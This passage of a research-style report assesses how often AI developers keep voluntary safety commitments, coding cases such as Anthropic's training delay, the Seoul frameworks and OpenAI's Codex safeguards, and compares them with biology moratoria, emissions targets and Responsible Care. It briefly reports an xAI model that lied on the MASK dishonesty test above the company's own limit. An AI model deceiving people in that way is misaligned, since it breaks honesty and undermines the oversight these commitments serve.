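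Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of Amodei's proposed legislation but considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He doubted that encouraging rivals to copy those practices justified racing the rivals to superintelligence. He wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

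Anthropic had reasons to make an announcement. Shortly before its stock market debut on 19 November, Nolan reported, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress met, and suspected a ploy. Amodei plainly wanted lawmakers to notice the delay, since he announced it in an essay about legislation. But this also gives Anthropic a reason to keep its word, because breaking it in January would embarrass the company just as Congress began considering his proposals.

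### What would settle the code in January

The training delay is coded as **open**. The commitment would count as kept if Anthropic starts pretraining in January or later, and at least six weeks after the date it originally planned. If that date was before 20 November, the delay must be longer than six weeks to reach January. Further training of existing models would not break the commitment.

The best evidence of when the run began would be a dated statement from Anthropic, backed by METR or another evaluator working inside the company. Such evaluators could learn the start date, which outsiders could not do for most of the earlier holds. Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by February, would be a natural place to give it. Without outside confirmation, the code would rest on the developer's word, as it does for OpenAI's largest training run.

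If Anthropic announced in December that it was starting training early, the code would be "withdrawn". If an employee or an evaluator proved that it had secretly started before January, the code would be "breached". Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected a whistleblower in that case, which is plausible because many employees joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety. Silence in January would be weak evidence either way, since Anthropic might still be waiting. If the company later released the model without ever saying when pretraining had begun, the code would be "lapsed".

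Starting the training run on time would show little about whether security and alignment had improved, unless Anthropic also published what it changed and how it tested those changes. Extending the delay would be stronger evidence of restraint, because it would mean that Anthropic had put its own safety findings ahead of its schedule.

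## Audits of AI companies' wider pledges

Several studies have scored companies on wider pledges, such as testing models, protecting their weights and publishing a safety policy. These studies cover more companies than the cases discussed so far, but they mostly measure what companies disclose. Few of the pledges required a company to delay or restrict a release.

### The White House commitments, 2023

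Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024. The eight commitments covered red-teaming (testing a model by trying to attack or misuse it), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on models, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

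The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, not news reports or leaks, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

One indicator covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program" to guard against employees who might steal a model. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had such a programme. Amazon got zero because the researchers found no evidence of one covering its Nova models. The researchers did not test whether Anthropic's programme worked, and Amazon may have had a better one that it never described in public. Anthropic would presumably have kept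 its point in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to stop, because the programme would still have existed.

The average company scored 52 percent, according to Wang and colleagues' abstract. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

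Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. The average is 23 percent in the detailed score table because Palantir has all three points there, although the text lists it among the zeros. Both averages are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a company that protects its weights well has good reason not to publish how. A zero could therefore mean weak security or secrecy.

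The audit counted a company as failing a commitment if it had said nothing about it, but gave full credit for commitments that did not apply. Companies that made no audio or image models, for example, automatically got all four points for marking AI-generated content, which helped make this the highest-scoring commitment, at 92 percent. Without those four points, Anthropic's score would fall from 80 to 77 percent.

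A yes-or-no point also shows little about how well a company carried out a commitment. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged a year after the first commitments that most companies were technically meeting most of them, but often weakly. Microsoft, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft both points for that commitment at the end of the year.

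OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, although the Washington Post had reported that the company rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. If so, OpenAI kept its promise to test the model but left little chance that the results would delay the launch.

The 52 percent average is therefore a poor base rate for delays, which the White House commitments never required.

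### The disputed promise to the UK's AI Safety Institute

The British government hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Afterward, many people in AI policy, including some at the UK's new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), believed that leading developers had promised to let the institute test models before release. In spring 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first giving the institute access. Anthropic had already released Claude 3 in March without letting the institute test it first. Critics accused the companies of breaking their word.

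No known public text contains such a promise. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made an ambiguous statement about it, and he had reason to claim as much success as possible. The safety testing plan that governments and companies agreed to does not appear to commit the companies to submitting future models.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was a "nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at the institute and at one of the companies reportedly disputed Politico's account, saying in private that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early.

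The episode has no code in this record, for the same reason that Anthropic's alleged promise not to advance the frontier is left out. The companies could have cleared this up by publishing what they had agreed to, but they did not, which let the belief spread.

### The Seoul commitments, 2024

The next set of pledges did include a promise to hold models back. On 21 May 2024 the British government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text that companies had agreed to at the summit. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by 10 February 2025.

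Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

On paper, the Seoul promise is as strong as the promise to pause that Anthropic later dropped. But each company chose its own thresholds, so what it had promised was undefined until it published them. If a company never published any, nobody could identify a model it should have held back. This record therefore codes specific promises in the companies' frameworks and does not count the Seoul promise again for each signatory.

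METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories had published a framework by early 2025. Combined with the later history of xAI's framework, it gives this count:

| What the company published | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A draft by the deadline and a full framework six months late | xAI | None |
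| A related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the original 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The grades depend partly on opinions about how good each policy was. The share of original signatories that kept the promise on time also depends on the test. It is 63 percent if xAI's draft counts, 56 percent if it doesn't, and 38 percent if a company had to fulfil every part.

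The deadline prompted companies to publish frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies had published or announced at least 12 by November 2025, over half of them that year. But progress then nearly stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks, the same number as in early 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

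The requirement to publish a framework was also fairly easy to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18 percent, and the paper calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54 percent. These scores rate what the policies contain, not whether companies follow them.

Some frameworks also weakened the promise they were supposed to implement. In its February 2025 version, Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to secure its most dangerous models only as far as "commercially practicable". A company could count as having kept its commitment by publishing a framework on time, even if that framework made the promise not to deploy easier to escape.

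### Releases that tested the frameworks

No independent body is known to have fully audited whether companies comply with their frameworks. The closest thing in 2026 is a list of apparent violations kept by the Midas Project. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of them. The list cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate because it includes only suspected violations, not the releases that followed the rules.

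#### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The clearest case concerns xAI, which said in its full framework, published in August 2025, that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act as agents, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

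This record codes xAI's limit as "breached", the first to receive that code. The promise was a week old when the model exceeded its numerical limit. xAI could have defended itself better by citing another part of its framework, which said that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". If it had openly relied on that passage, the code would be "withdrawn". Few companies can be judged this clearly, because most set no numerical limits.

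#### OpenAI's safeguards for a coding model

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models at that level to have safeguards against their own misbehaviour. The company's safety report acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability, so under that interpretation nobody could reliably tell when the commitment applied. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous.

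The code is **lapsed** because OpenAI released the model without showing that it had met the condition. Anyone who accepts Mowshowitz's and Adler's reading would choose "breached".

#### Google's late safety reports

Google has released models before publishing their safety reports. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model card, a short document on a model's abilities and risks. Google described that first release as experimental.

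A similar dispute arose on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

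If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days without a published safety report. Outsiders could not read the test results during that time, but Google may still have run the tests. This record excludes rules about tests and reports, so neither Google case gets a code. Late reports still make other promises harder to check, because outsiders often learn from these reports whether a model has crossed a threshold.

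#### Who would check

California's law on frameworks sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a company can choose which document the law covers. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The company could therefore pass a legal audit even if it had dropped a voluntary promise to pause.

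Outside reviews are slowly becoming more common. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic has promised to commission one about once a year and that an Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large developers. Anthropic's reviewers will check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. For example, they could confirm that the right people approved a release without judging whether the company should have delayed it.

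### The AI Safety Index, July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, graded nine companies in its July 2026 index. Seven outside experts assessed evidence on 37 indicators, including current harms, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C-plus, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

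More relevant here is the index's finding that four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own:

| Company | The change the reviewers identified |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors |
| OpenAI | Its revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | It in effect voided the promises to pause in earlier versions of its framework |
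| Meta | It retreated from its promises to pause, in a way the index does not specify |

These changes differ in seriousness. Anthropic removed a promise, which is coded as withdrawn in this record. OpenAI added an escape clause that it isn't known to have used. The index does not compare the old and new wording for Google DeepMind and Meta, so it doesn't show exactly what they gave up, and both changes are left uncoded here.

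The index also groups all four companies as having reversed earlier bans on military use. This grouping is too broad for judging particular promises, since Anthropic has kept its two specific limits.

The reviewers' views may have affected the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several panel members share its concerns. Their views matter less for the finding about promises to pause, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, because anyone can check those companies' changes in the published policies. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but it doesn't explain why the company had not yet published the framework it promised in Seoul.

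As in the White House study, companies that disclosed little tended to score badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Four companies did not answer its survey. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, but Anthropic's rating is based on its own survey answer. A company that describes its work in detail can therefore score better than one that does the same work but discloses less, and neither score shows what the company would do if a test result threatened a launch.

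By the time of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But these statements applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the three companies defined what would start or end a pause. The statements do not count as commitments in this record because no company had said it would hold anything back on its own.

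Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies were now planning to release new systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. Later events don't fully support his claim. The index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic postponed its next training run. Both companies had weakened their standing promises to stop, yet both held something back within six months without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

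## Voluntary commitments in biology, climate policy and the chemical industry

Several of the AI promises are still open, but comparable promises in other fields ended years ago. Biologists twice stopped experiments they thought might be dangerous. More than 1,000 companies set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, and the American chemical industry adopted a safety programme after its reputation collapsed in the 1980s.

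### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971, a microbiologist named Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. Pollack feared that the genes would end up in *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg paused the riskiest part of the work that autumn.

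By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier method, so one laboratory's restraint now had little effect. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about a third type, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

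*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a 1974 letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives two versions of the condition for ending the moratorium. In one, scientists would wait for a better evaluation of the hazards or for adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The other required only "attempts" at evaluation and "some resolution" of the open questions. The letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the moratorium a rough review date.

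#### Who complied

Some of those who signed had a good deal to lose, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had not signed, replied with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he was already doing. Others complained about the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

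That description comes largely from people who took part. Grace cites an article by Berg for it. Falkow (2012), who spoke at the 1975 meeting, also wrote in *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 “Affair”* that scientists observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that no breach is known than that none occurred. Still, a secret breach would have gained a scientist very little because, as Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, researchers get credit for a discovery by publishing it with enough evidence for others to confirm it.

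#### How it ended

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. On the last evening a law professor frightened the audience by describing their possible legal liability. The organisers then stayed up all night writing a statement.

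The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly for a sentence by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people voted against the full statement, which set the terms for ending the moratorium. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, were among the eleven who had called for the moratorium.

The stricter version of the condition may not have been met. The scientists had few data on the hazards, and the best new idea for containing them relied on bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which researchers still had to develop. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait until such organisms existed. But the scientists had held the meeting they promised and replaced the moratorium with rules. By the standards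 applied to AI developers here, the moratorium was **kept**, though a strict reader could argue it ended a little early.

The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines still ruled out a few experiments. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the danger was small.

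### The pause on altered flu viruses, 2012–13

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1, a bird flu virus, spread more easily among mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board had asked both teams to leave key details out of their papers.

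The researchers said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and other organisations review their policies. Sixty days was far too short for that, and a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer pause. The pause lasted until 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had decided on what terms to allow it. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, were to wait until the US government had finished its rules.

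No breach of the pause is publicly known. The announcement set up no inspections, so outsiders relied on the laboratories, their institutions and their funders for information about compliance. Publication was a weak check, because a paper that appeared in 2013 would not necessarily show when the researchers had done the experiments. The pause would count as **kept**, since the researchers observed the 60 days and held back for about ten months more. By the end, however, government policy was determining when scientists with American funding could restart.

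### Why the moratoria are a favourable comparison

Scientists in both cases stopped together. No one who observed the 1974 moratorium was beaten to publication by a rival who ran the prohibited experiments, whereas others copied GPT-2 while OpenAI withheld it. The moratoria are therefore more like the coordinated slowdown that Amodei has proposed than like a developer holding back a model alone, which limits how much they should raise an estimate of how often AI developers keep their commitments.

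The small number of people involved probably helped. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thought the small size of the field had made agreement easier in 1975, and that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make it harder today. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, which should make agreement easier still, but each has more to lose because they already sell the models they would have to hold back. In the 1970s, most of the money was still to come. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech, the company Boyer helped found to exploit it, dates from 1976.

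Biologists also had a common funder. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA research and had funded both teams that altered H5N1. It did not enforce the 1974 moratorium, but it made the guidelines that followed binding on the researchers it funded and could withdraw support from anyone who ignored them. Commercial laboratories were free to ignore the guidelines but apparently followed them, which suggests that reputation and the fear of legislation mattered too. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who may prefer a faster release.

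A biologist who defied colleagues by breaking a voluntary commitment would have needed those same colleagues' approval to publish and win grants. An AI company can release a model that other developers consider reckless and still find plenty of buyers. Employees can resign or protest, as Google's did over Project Maven, but no professional body can stop their employer from training a model.

The fields differ less clearly in speed. Berg told Grace that within about a year of his team's difficult early work, making recombinant DNA had become simple enough for a high school experiment. Even so, a biologist who paused for seven months lost some results and perhaps priority for a discovery, while an AI developer who did the same could fall a full generation of models behind.

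Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organiser, all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. AI companies that judge their own safeguards face the same temptation, and more money is involved.

### Corporate emissions targets for 2020

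Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms with emissions targets due in 2020, a sample that is more useful for a base rate than two cases. The data came from CDP, which asks companies every year about their emissions and their progress towards any targets. The researchers counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a firm's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

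| Outcome | Firms | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8 percent) | The firm reported that it had reached a target, and it had missed no other |
| Missed | 88 (8.5 percent) | The firm was still reporting on a target in 2021 and had not reached it |
| Silently dropped | 320 (30.7 percent) | The firm stopped reporting on its target before 2021 without having reached it |

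The success rate depends heavily on how silent firms are counted. Among firms that reported a final result, 88 percent had met their targets. If every silently dropped target counts as a failure, the rate is 61 percent. Neither figure is quite right, because some firms dropped a target that they were going to miss and others replaced it with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements. It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

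Jiang and colleagues could check some of the silent firms. For those that had promised to cut emissions by an absolute amount, they compared the target with the firm's reported 2020 emissions and found that 63 percent would have missed it. If the same share of all 320 silent firms missed their targets, about 72 percent of the whole sample would have met theirs. This estimate is rough because other silent firms had promised cuts relative to sales or output, which the researchers could not check.

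The study may also overstate firms' success. Firms reported their own progress, and a firm that met one target and quietly dropped another still counted as a success. The study also left out companies that stopped answering CDP altogether. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

#### What happened to firms that missed

The researchers found that missing a target had no significant effect on a firm's share price, environmental ratings, tone of media coverage or number of environmental proposals from shareholders, except that firms which missed unambitious targets got lower scores from one rating agency. By contrast, firms had received better ratings and more favourable coverage after announcing their targets.

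Most people never learned of the failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those 78 firms acknowledged the failure in them. The media covered only FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted missing their targets. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8 percent worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2 percent worse. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused this, but a manager who noticed them would have a reason not to disclose a missed target.

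Climate targets remain common even though companies face weak consequences for missing them. In *Emission Impossible*, Tonello (2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

Silently dropping an emissions target closely resembles letting a hold on a release lapse, as Google did with Imagen and IBM did with face recognition. In both fields, companies get publicity as soon as they announce a commitment, but the outcome comes years later, when fewer people are paying attention. AI developers get more scrutiny than the average manufacturer, which could help keep them to their commitments. Firms with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them.

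The comparison is also weaker because a firm can cut its emissions and still sell everything it makes, while a developer that holds back a model gives up the sales. The firms had years to reach their targets, in industries that mostly change slowly, and one firm's success did not depend on its competitors' restraint. Cost still mattered, as targets disappeared more often in high-emitting industries, and about 39 percent of energy firms silently dropped theirs. No common funder or professional body could punish these firms, which makes them more like AI companies than the biologists were.

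### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and by 1990 only 14 percent held a favourable opinion of it. The industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

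The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. These specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association each year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

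#### Members compared with non-members

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. It used the reports of toxic chemical releases that US law required from factories to compare about 1,500 companies, with 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because some are far more dangerous than others. To account for large plants releasing more than small ones, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

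Responsible Care members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster. In the main analysis, they improved more slowly. That result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, which in effect compares each company with itself over time. This method could detect an effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

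The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry improved faster after 1990 than before. The comparison with non-members shows that it would have been a mistake to present members' share of this decline as a success for the programme, as a report on members alone could have done.

King and Lenox measured only toxic releases, so members may have done better on accidents or transport safety. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them appear to pollute more. But the finding fits the programme's design. A company could join, benefit from the better public image and make little extra effort, because outsiders had trouble telling the serious members from the rest.

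#### After outside checks

The industry later made the programme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a page published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that a federal report credited the study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

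These are favourable opinions about the reforms, not measurements of their effect on pollution. Auditors certify that a company has the required management procedures and follows them, and a company can pass without reducing its emissions. The original study's data stop in 1996, so finding out whether certification worked would require repeating its comparison of members with non-members for later years.

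Responsible Care resembles the frontier safety frameworks more than a single decision to hold something back. In both cases, companies facing public suspicion adopted broad policies, set many of their own targets and reported on themselves. Lenox (2004) adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. AI developers face a similar temptation, since a disaster caused by one company could bring strict regulation for all of them.

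The chemical industry had many more companies than the AI industry and changed more slowly, and Responsible Care never asked its members to withhold a product. Cutting waste could also save them money. Neither industry had a common funder, and the threat of losing trade association membership was a weak professional sanction if nobody ever lost it. Outsiders could judge chemical companies more easily in one respect, because the law required every large plant to publish its emissions. No comparable public record exists of what AI developers train or use internally.

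King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants that another scholar had judged highly successful. The institute covered fewer companies, which competed less because the government regulated their business. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency with the power to close a plant. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

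## What rate the cases support

Evidence from biology and industry can adjust an estimate for AI developers, but the estimate has to start from the developers' own record. That record holds 29 coded promises by nine companies. They fall into three groups, according to what the developer said at the start:

- temporary holds, in which the developer kept back a model or a training run until a date, or until it had taken a step it named, such as adding safeguards;
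- open-ended restrictions, in which the developer kept a product from the public or from certain customers and named no end that was in its own hands;
- conditional promises, which apply only if a stated event occurs.

Sorting the holds by how long they actually lasted would make the short ones look better than they should. Google's hold on Imagen, for example, would be excluded from the short group because it went badly, lasting 20 months and then gradually lapsing.

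One code has changed, for OpenAI's training pause of 25 September 2026. The pause earlier counted as lapsed because OpenAI was not known to have shown that it added the safeguards it had promised. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. Training had reportedly restarted on 1 October, but the announcement shows only that the pause lasted no more than four weeks. Similar evidence was enough in this record for OpenAI's largest training run, so the September pause now counts as kept. No outsider is known to have checked the new measures.

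| Group | Developer | What it promised to hold back | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | OpenAI | The full GPT-2 model | Almost 9 months, 2019 | Kept |
| Temporary | Google | Imagen | About 20 months, 2022–24 | Lapsed |
| Temporary | OpenAI | Its open-weight model | 25 days, 2025 | Kept |
| Temporary | Anthropic | General release of a Mythos-level model | About 2 months, 2026 | Kept |
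| Temporary | OpenAI | Release of Astra | 27 days, 2026 | Kept |
| Temporary | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | More than 2 weeks, 2026 | Kept |
| Temporary | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Between 6 days and 4 weeks, 2026 | Kept |
| Temporary | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, from November 2026 | Open |
| Temporary | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Since autumn 2026 | Open |
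| Open-ended | Google | AI for weapons and some surveillance | 6 years 8 months, 2018–25 | Withdrawn |
| Open-ended | Axon | Face matching on body cameras | Almost 6½ years, 2019–25 | Withdrawn |
| Open-ended | IBM | General-purpose face recognition | 3 years, 2020–23 | Lapsed |
| Open-ended | Amazon | Face comparison for police investigations | Almost 6 years by May 2026 | Open |
| Open-ended | Microsoft | Face recognition for US police departments | 6½ years by December 2026 | Open |
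| Open-ended | Meta | Face recognition in Facebook photos | 5 years by November 2026 | Open |
| Open-ended | Meta | The LLaMA weights | Just under 5 months, 2023 | Withdrawn |
| Open-ended | OpenAI | Military uses | At least 9 months, to January 2024 | Lapsed |
| Open-ended | OpenAI | Voice Engine | 21 months by the end of 2025 | Open |
| Open-ended | Anthropic | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | More than 2 years by December 2026 | Open |
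| Open-ended | Anthropic | Mythos models, except for vetted users | 8 months by December 2026 | Open |
| Open-ended | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent, from September 2026 | Kept |
| Conditional | Anthropic | All training and releases, if protections fell behind | 2 years 5 months, 2023–26 | Withdrawn |
| Conditional | Anthropic | Models that may help novices make weapons, unless they have ASL-3 protections | In use since May 2025 | Kept |
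| Conditional | Anthropic | The same models, unless secured against most insiders | 7 months, 2024–25 | Withdrawn |
| Conditional | Anthropic | Development, if it has a clear lead or all close rivals are better protected | Since February 2026 | Untested |
| Conditional | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Since November 2026 | Untested |
| Conditional | OpenAI | Work on a Critical model until a standard exists | About 16 months, 2025–26 | Lapsed |
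| Conditional | OpenAI | Models rated High in cybersecurity, unless they have safeguards against their own misbehaviour | About 10 months, 2025–26 | Lapsed |
| Conditional | xAI | Models that lie more than half the time on a test | 1 week, 2025 | Breached |

Developers kept eight of the 19 resolved promises, withdrew five, let five lapse and breached one. Eight more are open and two are untested.

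### Estimating a rate from a few cases

Developers kept six of the seven temporary holds that have ended, or 86 percent. With so few cases, that share is a poor forecast of how often they will keep future holds. A company that had made one promise and kept it would have a share of 100 percent, but its next promise would still be uncertain.

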